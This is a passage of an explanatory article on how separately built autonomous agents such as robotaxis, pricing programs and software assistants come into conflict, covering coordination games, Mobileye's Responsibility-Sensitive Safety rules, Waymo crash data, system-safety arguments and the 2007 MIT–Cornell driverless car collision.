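# Conflicts between separately built AI systems in a shared fleet

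## How machines that work well alone come into conflict

Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and software assistants increasingly share streets, servers and networks, but their makers mostly build and test them one at a time. A machine that works well alone can still block, mislead or damage another. The cause may be how the two respond to each other, rather than a fault that an engineer could find in either one alone.

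An incident in Miami Beach, which the Miami New Times described in 2026, looks like a case of this. Two driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stood motionless at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road, both apparently trying to make a turn, while traffic built up behind one of them. One car turns right before the 21-second video ends. The newspaper gave no cause, and Waymo did not immediately answer its request for comment. The video doesn't establish whether each car was waiting for the other or something else was holding one of them up. Waymo also ran both cars, so the incident doesn't show a conflict between different companies' systems.

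### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. Driverless cars are agents, and so are software assistants that can send messages and book tables. The term is used loosely. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey of what can go wrong when such systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve it for the more autonomous and self-sufficient systems, but acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Programmers may write that rule out in full, or a learning process may produce it from examples or trial and error, in which case nobody may be able to state it in words.

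A *fleet* is many agents operating in the same space or on the same resource. In the car trade, the word usually means one company's vehicles, such as the nearly 4,000 that Waymo had on the road in August 2026 (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). The definition here is wider and includes all the driverless cars in a city, whoever runs them, or all the pricing programs on one online marketplace. Some members of such a fleet will be *separately built agents*, meaning that their makers designed or trained them without the others present.

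An *interaction failure* is a harm that comes from how agents respond to one another, and it may not appear when testers run each agent alone. A rough test is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without the other agent. A car that runs a red light because of a dirty camera has failed by itself, even if it hits another robot. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

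### Same goals and different goals

Agents with the same goal can still fail to act compatibly, which is called *miscoordination*. Hammond and colleagues define "the same goal" strictly. Two runners who both want the gold medal have different goals, because each wants to win it and only one can. Two teammates share a goal if they care only about whether their team wins. Humans seldom meet this standard, since a player would also like to score the winning point, but an engineer can give two machines exactly the same objective.

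In a *conflict of goals*, agents want different outcomes and fail to reach one that all of them would prefer to a fight or a standstill. Hammond and colleagues call this "conflict" and define it as agents with partly differing aims reaching an outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one of them could have gained without any other losing. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants look full and nobody can book.

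The remedy for a conflict depends on whether the agents share a goal. If they do, they need only a way to communicate. One announces what it will do and the others adjust, and none has a reason to lie or deviate. If their goals differ, an announcement may be a bluff. Traffic falls between these cases but is much closer to the first, since, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a collision harms both cars far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either.

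### Two cars and one gap

Suppose two cars meet head on at a gap in the road wide enough for only one. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the car that goes scores 10 and the one that waits scores 8. If both yield, each scores 0. If both go, they crash and lose 1,000 each. The numbers are made up, but the outcomes would rank in the same order on any narrow street.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
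|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A −1,000, B −1,000 | A 10, B 8 |
| **Car A yields** | A 8, B 10 | A 0, B 0 |

If car B is going to yield, car A does best to go, because it scores 10 instead of 0. If car B is going to go, car A does best to yield, because it scores 8 instead of −1,000. The same holds with the names swapped. So there are two stable solutions, "A goes, B yields" and "B goes, A yields". Game theorists call each one an equilibrium, because neither car can improve its score by changing its own choice alone. The scores don't determine which of the two to choose, because the cars are in identical positions and any argument that A should go first applies equally to B.

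Drivers break the tie with a *convention*, which is one of several equally good ways of acting and works only if everyone uses the same one, such as driving on the right. At the gap, the convention could be that the car that arrives first goes first, or that the car heading uphill does. If one manufacturer builds the first-come rule into its cars and a rival builds in the uphill rule, each manufacturer's cars work perfectly with each other, with one car always going and one always waiting, for an average score of 9.

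When two cars of different makes meet, both go if the first-come car arrived first and the other is heading uphill. Both yield if the first-come car arrived second and the other is heading downhill. If arrival order and slope are independent and evenly split, a quarter of these meetings end in a crash and another quarter in a standstill, and the average score falls from 9 to about −245. Machine-learning researchers use the term *self-play* for pairing an agent with the partners it trained with, and *cross-play* for pairing it with agents from a separate training run. A high score in self-play does not guarantee a high score in cross-play.

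Real cars creep forward, watch and brake rather than making a single choice, so most of these crashes would become sudden braking instead. But with the payoffs in the same table, caution can leave both cars waiting. If *p* is the probability that the other car will go, then going is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average, and yielding is worth 8*p*. Going is better only when *p* is below 10/1,018, or just under 1%. A car should therefore hold back unless it is more than 99% sure that the other one will, and two cars that both reason this way will both hold back and score nothing.

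Choosing at random does little to help. If each car goes with exactly that probability of just under 1%, neither can gain by changing its odds, so this is also an equilibrium, and the only one that treats the cars alike. But both cars still wait in 98% of single encounters, and the average score is about 0.08. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if one car becomes slightly more likely to go, the other does best to yield every time, and the pair moves to one of the two stable solutions.

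Makers of programs for two-player games such as chess or poker, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, avoid this difficulty. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. Hammond and colleagues note that designers can therefore perfect such a program without taking other players into account. At the gap in the road, "go" is also part of an equilibrium, but its result depends on what the other machine does.

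They also ran an experiment on clashing conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described pictures of road scenes, and the two trained copies then chose what to do. In 31 of 40 simulations, they never opened a clear path for the emergency vehicle. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Forty runs is a small sample, and the experimenters picked two rules that contradict each other, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often real fleets would clash. Still, the training that made each model correct by its own country's rules made the pair worse at clearing a path.

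### Four ways in which it goes wrong

**Mistaken expectations.** Each agent acts on a forecast of what the other will do, and a wrong forecast can cause a collision. For example, two cars may both pull out because each predicts that the other will wait. In a possible example from San Francisco in December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street, and a third, coming the other way, stopped behind them. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* described residents who could not get out of their driveways. Waymo confirmed the incident and said the contact happened during a multi-point turn on a congested street, in a statement carried by California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. A wrong forecast could explain the contact, but so could a simple misjudgement of distance, which a car could make even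 next to a parked van.

A **deadlock** is a standstill in which each agent waits for another in a closed circle. Four cars that reach a crossroads together, each required to give way to the car on its right, will wait forever if they all follow the rule. One car has to act differently from the others, as the car in Miami Beach did by turning right, if that was a deadlock. Robotaxi companies also have *remote assistance*, human staff who respond when a driverless vehicle requests guidance on how to proceed. Tests are needed to show how readily cautious driving policies cause deadlocks in ordinary traffic.

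In a **feedback loop**, one agent's output is the other's input, and each response pushes the next one further. A well-documented small example involves two very simple pricing programs. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, listed on Amazon from $1,730,045.91. He checked the page daily and worked out the pattern, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, the two adjustments raised the price by about 27% a round. Eight rounds took it from $3,536,675.57, which Eisen saw on his second day of watching, to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

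Eisen inferred the rules from the prices without seeing either program, but they fit the figures to within rounding. Each rule makes sense on its own. The seller profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the other sellers. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. If the factors had multiplied to less than 1, the same two programs would have driven the price toward zero. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed, to $134.97. The programs apparently continued to push the price up after that, since Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The sellers were competitors, so this was a conflict of goals, but an unusual one because neither could gain from a price that no customer would pay.

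**Correlated failure** occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share software or circumstances. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese company Baidu, froze simultaneously in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A hundred independent faults at the same moment are hardly credible, so the cars must have shared a cause, whatever it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars also blocked roads during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. This is only partly an interaction failure, since each car might also have stopped on an empty road. But the harm is much greater when many cars stop together, because a hundred stalled taxis can close a district. Software agents are vulnerable to the same kind of failure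 because a small number of underlying models is likely to power many of them.

### Where the remedy might lie

Engineers and researchers propose different remedies. Some would change each machine's own rules; a price ceiling in either bookseller's program would have stopped the climb. Others think that rules for individual machines can never be enough, and want someone to analyse and design the system as a whole. Others advocate a shared protocol or a common coordinator, which would determine which of the two cars at the gap goes first. Some machine learning researchers would train agents with many unfamiliar partners until they can deal with new ones.

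These four views differ on five questions. Do cautious vehicles keep traffic moving? Is a fleet safer if its machines run the same software or different software? Can machines settle a trade-off between them without a plan made beforehand? Do more capable agents settle conflicts better? Can testers find the harmful combinations before deployment, and who is responsible for the ones they miss?

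## The view that each vehicle should be made safe by its own rules

One way to prevent conflicts between vehicles is to give each one rules strict enough that it never causes a crash, whoever or whatever it meets. Three engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, and offered a proof that cars will not collide if they all follow them.

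"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof of safety because, it argues, test driving could not supply the evidence in time. By its estimate, an hour of human driving carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would restart whenever the driving software changed. Chance can also distort the result, since a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37% chance of completing any particular million hours without one. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because human drivers may react to a new program in ways that the simulator's makers did not foresee.

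Experience since then supports them on this point. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but Waymo still does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it needs more miles to reach statistical significance.

### What a careful car owes to others

No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. On a busy highway, a car surrounded by other cars has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. That duty obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and RSS uses numbers to define what is reasonable instead of leaving it to courts.

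RSS has five rules. A car must not run into the one ahead, and it must not cut in recklessly. It may go first when others give way, but it may not force them to. It must take care where its view is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of duties, interprets it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. A car that changed lanes only when nobody behind would have to adjust could wait a very long time in heavy traffic, so RSS lets it merge into a smaller gap as long as the others have room to respond.

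### The minimum following distance

The rule against hitting the car ahead becomes a formula for the gap between two cars in the same lane. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will, while the rear car is slow to notice, speeds up in the meantime and then brakes only gently.

Let *v*₁ be the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car takes *t* seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car never brakes harder than *B*.

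During its reaction time the rear car covers *v*₁*t* metres at its original speed, plus ½*at*² because it may be accelerating. Its speed is then *v*₁ + *at*. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from a speed *v* needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, so it travels *v*²/2*b*. The rear car's braking distance is therefore (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b*. The front car also moves forward before it stops, by at least *v*₂²/2*B*, and the rear car can use that space too. The minimum gap is

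*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

| Part of the distance | Formula | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during its reaction time | *v*₁*t* = 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
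| Extra travel from accelerating | ½*at*² = ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Rear car's gentlest braking | (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b* = 21²/8 | 55.1 |
| Minus the front car's hardest braking | *v*₂²/2*B* = 20²/16 | −25.0 |
| **Minimum gap** | | **40.4** |

That is about two seconds of driving. Most of the distance comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough.

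### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

In RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below this minimum, usually well before a crash is near. The rear car must then make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the *proper response*. During its reaction time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off while the gap is too short. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

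The proof follows a pair of cars from one safe moment to the next. The cars cannot touch while the gap between them is safe, because the gap would have to become unsafe first. At the instant it becomes unsafe, the gap is exactly the minimum distance, which leaves the rear car room to stop even in the bad case. The response therefore ends without contact, with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car. The pair is back in a safe position when the rear car next moves, so the same reasoning applies to every later emergency.

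The rules for sideways movement are much the same. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so a car has to respond only when both gaps are too small, and it corrects whichever gap became too small last. For example, a car brakes if it has come up behind another, and two cars side by side stop drifting if they have drifted too close together.

A car in traffic works out its duty to each neighbouring car separately and then follows the strictest one. This is possible because no duty requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a car had to accelerate whenever another approached fast from behind, it could have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front, and engineers would have to analyse all three cars together. Defenders of RSS can therefore answer the objection that safe parts need not make a safe whole,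 at least for collisions, because they chose the duties so that a guarantee for every pair of cars is a guarantee for the whole road.

At junctions, RSS gives one route priority, and a car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters. A driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if there is room to do so. Where a building or a parked bus blocks the view, a car may assume that hidden traffic keeps to some maximum speed, and must approach slowly enough to be safe from anything within that limit. The rules prevent a crash between the two cars that met at a narrow gap in the road, since both must brake, but they do not determine which car then gets through.

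Other researchers have checked part of the model by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translates it into the language of KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems, and proves that it prevents collisions along the lane. The proof also applies to driving code generated from the verified model, but it does not cover sideways movement.

### What the proof takes for granted

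The argument assumes that the car has correctly detected what is around it. If its sensors miss a stopped lorry, the car will keep a correct distance from everything else but drive into the lorry. Mobileye treats this as a separate problem. It aims for no errors in driving decisions, but for perception it aims only for a very long average time between failures. It uses two groups of sensors, one of cameras and the other of radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and each group has to detect objects without help from the other. Mobileye calculates the chance that both groups miss an object by multiplying their individual chances of missing it, which is correct only if the groups fail independently.

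Brakes and road surface matter too. If ice limited the rear car's braking in the example to 3 m/s², it would need 58.8 m instead of 40.4 m. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to recognise ice in time to use them.

The rules also depend on how other drivers behave. A follower is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*, and raising *B* for extra safety requires a longer gap. With no limit on *B*, the follower has to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a car follows another at a proper distance and the front car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle ahead. RSS lets the follower assume that the front car was keeping its own distance from whatever lay ahead. If it wasn't, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle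 without having broken any rule, while the driver who did break one avoids the crash. This can't happen if everyone follows the rules, but human drivers often don't, so among them RSS guarantees only that the car's own decisions will not cause a crash.

### Why makers find it attractive

A car can follow these rules on the day it leaves the factory, even if no other vehicle does. It needs only the positions and speeds that its own sensors measure, not messages from anyone else. That is a considerable advantage on streets full of bicycles, old vans and pedestrians, which won't be connected to a network soon. Rival companies don't have to reveal their software or plans to each other. RSS also leaves open how a car chooses its actions, so a company can apply the same limits to a hand-written program or one learned from examples.

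An inspector can assess one company at a time. In March 2026, according to Mobileye (2026), the certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for cars that drive themselves without human supervision under set conditions. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes this as an assessment of how Mobileye governs safety, and reports that it confirmed conformity with a European Union regulation on automated vehicles. The audit didn't require another manufacturer's car, so it reveals little about how Mobileye's cars would interact with one.

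Competitors do have to meet on standards committees. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846 in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, and methods for checking that a model has considered them. It does not impose RSS or any other model. A typical question is whether to allow for a pedestrian leaping into the road at any moment, or only for what experience suggests a pedestrian might do. The committee included direct competitors. According to its status report of that June (IEEE, 2022), its departing chairman, Jack Weast, had taken a new post at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. Francesca Favaro of Waymo replaced him as acting chair, and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary.

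### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides most of the evidence from the road, though its published account of its methods does not mention RSS. The company tests every new version of its hardware and software against its own acceptance criteria. It supports the decision to release with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Its record therefore tests the broader idea that a company can make its own vehicle safe and check it alone.

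Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places. The latest results run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

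Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The adjustment for unreported crashes is debatable, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reports an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

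The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. It does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Its human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparing cars that have expensive new sensors with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, whereas its own cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo also cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Emergency braking alone does not seem to explain differences that large.

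Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end crashes, the type that the RSS formula addresses. At human rates, its cars would have been in 169 rear-end crashes that caused injury. They were in 88, a reduction of 48%, and those 88 made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. This may be because people drive into the back of Waymo's cars, which Waymo can't prevent by keeping its distance from the car ahead. But the published totals don't show which vehicle was in front, and Waymo does not release its view of who was to blame.

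An outside study found similar results, but they varied more. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries, than human drivers. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could not repeat the study for other companies because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, firms must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. An inspector could therefore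 check each maker separately, but the public can currently check only Waymo.

These are strong results for one company's cars in traffic made up almost entirely of human drivers. They are much weaker evidence about streets where most vehicles are driverless and come from several makers.

### When two makers choose different numbers

On such a street the rules might no longer match. Suppose maker A's cars assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², while maker B allows its cars to brake at up to 8 m/s². Behind a B car at 20 m/s, with the other values as before, an A car keeps a gap of 32.0 m instead of 40.4 m. If the B car brakes at 8 m/s² and the A car responds as slowly and gently as its rule permits, the A car will hit the B car at about 29 km/h. Both cars have followed their makers' rules, but the front car braked too hard by A's numbers and the rear car was too close by B's, so RSS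 no longer identifies who caused the crash.

Defenders can point out that the mismatch is dangerous only when the car in front brakes harder than the follower assumes. If the follower assumes 8 m/s² and the car in front never exceeds 6, the follower only leaves 8 m more space than it needs. The follower's maker also knows the car's own reaction time, acceleration and gentlest braking. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash when it safely can, and in this example the A car would stop in time if it braked at just over 4.7 m/s² instead of 4.

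Their main reply, though, is that makers should not be choosing these numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them, because the numbers determine what every driver may assume about every other. Mobileye still argues for this and compares it to a speed limit, which already indicates to drivers what level of risk society accepts on a given road. IEEE's guidance on applying the standard, IEEE (2024), describes how to find and validate suitable values for a given situation. But it does not list the values, so two careful companies could presumably follow it and arrive at different ones.

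The reply works well for following distance. A regulator could publish one braking limit for dry roads and another for wet ones, which would largely solve the problem. But this gives up some of the independence that made the approach attractive, since rivals whose cars never exchange messages on the road would still have to accept common limits beforehand. They would also need quite a few of them. Oncoming cars each depend on how hard the other will brake, and a car pulling out of a blind junction has to assume a top speed for traffic it can't see.

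## The view that the danger lies in the interaction itself

Two cars can each obey their maker's braking rules and still collide if one brakes harder than the other's maker assumed it would. Some safety engineers think that complicated systems often fail in this way. They argue that machines that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so someone has to analyse how they interact.

The idea is older than driverless cars. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT. She wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Older methods of hazard analysis mainly look for parts that might break. The method Leveson introduces in *STPA Handbook* also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that all work.

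One of her school's standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the descent. The legs unfolded on schedule. Sensors in the footpads picked up a vibration within their design limits and sent the computer a brief signal, as required. The computer then shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h. The lander sent back no data during the descent, so this account is a reconstruction. If it is right, every part worked as specified, and the lander was lost because the design treated a footpad signal as proof of landing when unfolding legs could also produce one.

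### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

A machine is safe only under certain conditions, and its makers may write down only some of them. Suppose machine A is safe as long as nothing nearby stops and then creeps forward. If nothing does this during A's tests, A will pass them. Machine B sometimes stops and creeps forward, which is harmless when B is alone, so B passes its tests too. When the two meet, A is outside the conditions its tests covered, although neither machine has broken down. To rule this out, someone has to compare each machine's behavior with the conditions the other needs to be safe.

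The inventors of RSS made this comparison when they chose each car's duties, so safety can add up if someone arranges it.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express the problem as a formula. Let *F* be a specification, which is true of a policy or a group of policies if all the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and false otherwise. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, trouble is possible because

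*F*(π₁ and π₂ together) ≠ *F*(π₁) and *F*(π₂).

The right-hand side is true if each agent meets the specification by itself. The left-hand side can still be false.

Altmann and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Two agents start in different rooms, equally far from the door, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. An agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so its best policy when alone is to take the shortest path through the door. The researchers trained the agents separately, as if they came from different vendors, and then put them together. Both arrived at the doorway at the same moment, and neither ever got through. Agents that calculated a shortest route instead of learning one also blocked each other. The researchers chose a layout that produces the clash, so the result doesn't indicate how common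 such clashes are. But it shows that two agents can keep each other from reaching their targets even when each acts in a way that would work if it were alone.

### The same argument about AI agents

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, applies the argument to software agents built on large language models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider what should be a favourable case, in which one organisation controls every agent. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to interact with an agent that sets up computer accounts and another that runs the payroll.

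Even among agents run by a single organisation, Reid and colleagues identify six kinds of failure. One agent's mistake can spread to the rest, messages can lose information, and agents built on similar models can share a weakness. Agents may also endorse each other's errors when the organisation was relying on an independent check, act on false assumptions about what another agent knows, or pursue their own tasks in ways that harm the whole system. Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often these failures happen. They leave agents with different owners to future work, and expect coordination to be harder there.

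The Mars lander's parts all served one mission, but Hammond and colleagues also consider agents with different owners. They object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and they doubt that making individual agents safer will be enough. An error rate that is tolerable in one agent may compound across a network. Agents that serve their own users faithfully can still come into conflict if the users' interests differ.

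In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) imagine two companies' cars that follow different conventions, meet head on and veer to the same side of the road. They accept that traffic law prevents much of this, and are more concerned about places where developers don't know what other programs are present. For example, several electricity companies might control their customers' car chargers and appliances, and each switch them on when demand is lowest. If all the companies choose the same moment, demand jumps and is no longer low at that time.

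People who hold this view also point out that the number of possible encounters grows quickly as systems are added. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so five systems make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. This number measures how much there is to check rather than how much danger there is, since many pairs will never meet and others will work together without conflict. It also leaves out problems that arise only when three or more systems interact.

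Much of this argument about AI agents rests on hypothetical cases. Chiodo and Müller describe their work as an early concept paper. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) consider research on the large-scale risks to be just beginning, and use invented scenarios to identify them. The evidence is much more detailed for a few older machines, including two driverless cars that collided in 2007.

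### Seven encounters in a six-hour race

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars shared the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, with human drivers in Ford Tauruses. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had organised the race, called the Urban Challenge. Each driverless car had to drive about 60 miles under California's traffic code. A person in a chase vehicle followed each one and could pause it or shut it down by radio.

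MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided four and a half hours into the race. Members of both teams investigated together, using the logs from both cars. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) also lists the other collisions and close calls between robots that day.

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
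| 1 h 00 | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a stationary queue and met two oncoming robots in turn | Officials paused Skynet and helped the others get by |
| 1 h 30 | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben changed lanes toward Knight Rider, which officials had just paused | Officials paused Ben in time |
| 2 h 00 | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made an emergency stop, and officials paused both |
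| 3 h 00 | Caroline, Talos | Talos tried to squeeze past Caroline, which was moving slowly toward it | Collision; Caroline left the race soon afterwards |
| 4 h 00 | Odin, Talos | Odin stopped at a junction, then both set off | Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 | Skynet, Talos | Talos passed Skynet as Skynet began to move | Collision; both finished the race |
| 5 h 20 | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped at a junction, then both set off | Ben stopped again, and Talos completed its turn |

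Talos took part in five of the seven encounters and in both collisions. Its true share may be smaller, because Fletcher and colleagues worked from the webcast and vehicle logs, and their own two cars account for all but one of the incidents.

Talos's encounters with Odin and with Ben at the junction have the same cause. In each, Talos gave way to an approaching car, which then stopped. Talos's software calculated how soon the other car would reach it, and because a stopped car would never arrive, the software treated the pause as permission to go. Talos set off, and so did the other car.

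The near miss between Ben and Knight Rider began when officials paused Knight Rider so that its chase vehicle, which had ended up behind Ben, could rejoin it. They paused it as soon as it had moved into the right lane, expecting Ben to continue past on the left. But Ben had already checked the right lane for space and started to move into it, so the pause button, which was there to prevent serious crashes, left a stationary robot car in Ben's path.

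### The MIT–Cornell collision

Skynet reached the junction first and had to turn onto the main circuit, close to concrete barriers on its right. Cornell's software drew the lane by joining the organisers' GPS points with straight lines. This works well on a straight road, but at this sharp turn the lines cut off a large part of the real lane, and the barriers occupied much of what remained. Skynet would not normally plan a path outside its lane, so small variations in its laser readings could make the turn look impossible. Each time that happened, the car braked.

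Then the software matched some sensor readings to the wrong objects and produced a phantom obstacle. Skynet braked hard. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but the limits it had placed on the car's path lasted a little longer, so the software declared the lane blocked and began a recovery routine. Skynet backed up, drove forward and stopped again. The programmers had prohibited a second reverse to keep the car from going back and forth forever, so the car started a timer and waited.

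Talos had meanwhile arrived behind Skynet's chase vehicle, where it should have queued. Because of a programming error, its map showed the lane as 3 m wider on the left than it was, and Talos drove past the chase vehicle to the stop line. It checked for traffic from the left, found none and set off around Skynet.

Talos's software divided objects into static and moving ones, without identifying which were vehicles, and predicted paths only for the moving ones. When Talos moved, its changing view could make a wall appear to move too, so MIT's programmers counted an object as moving only if it exceeded 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. An earlier version was designed to identify vehicles, but on one run it briefly lost track of a car, classified it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and went ahead out of turn. The team gave up identifying vehicles to prevent that mistake.

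On ordinary road, Talos kept a buffer zone in front of and behind stationary objects. It did not do so inside junctions, because the programmers expected stationary objects there to be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees. Talos's software treated Skynet as a cluster of fixed objects with a usable gap on its left. Talos had driven through similar gaps all day.

Just as Talos pulled out to pass, another small change in the readings made Skynet's turn look possible, and Skynet moved forward. Its software ignored Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet had drawn it and did not yet obstruct the path ahead. Skynet's side-facing lasers could measure only the rough position of a car alongside, not its speed. The software began tracking Talos as a moving object one second before the impact and lost track of it half a second later, when Talos was too close to sense properly.

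Talos turned right to line up with its new lane, which took it across the front of Skynet. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 m/s, and Talos would have predicted its path and given way only if it had been moving at least twice as fast. By 0.55 seconds before the collision, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe route. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible and keep the steering from the last workable route, which pointed toward Skynet. Talos was still travelling at 1.5 m/s when the cars collided, and both had minor scrapes.

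Fletcher and colleagues identify three contributing factors, all of which involved both cars:

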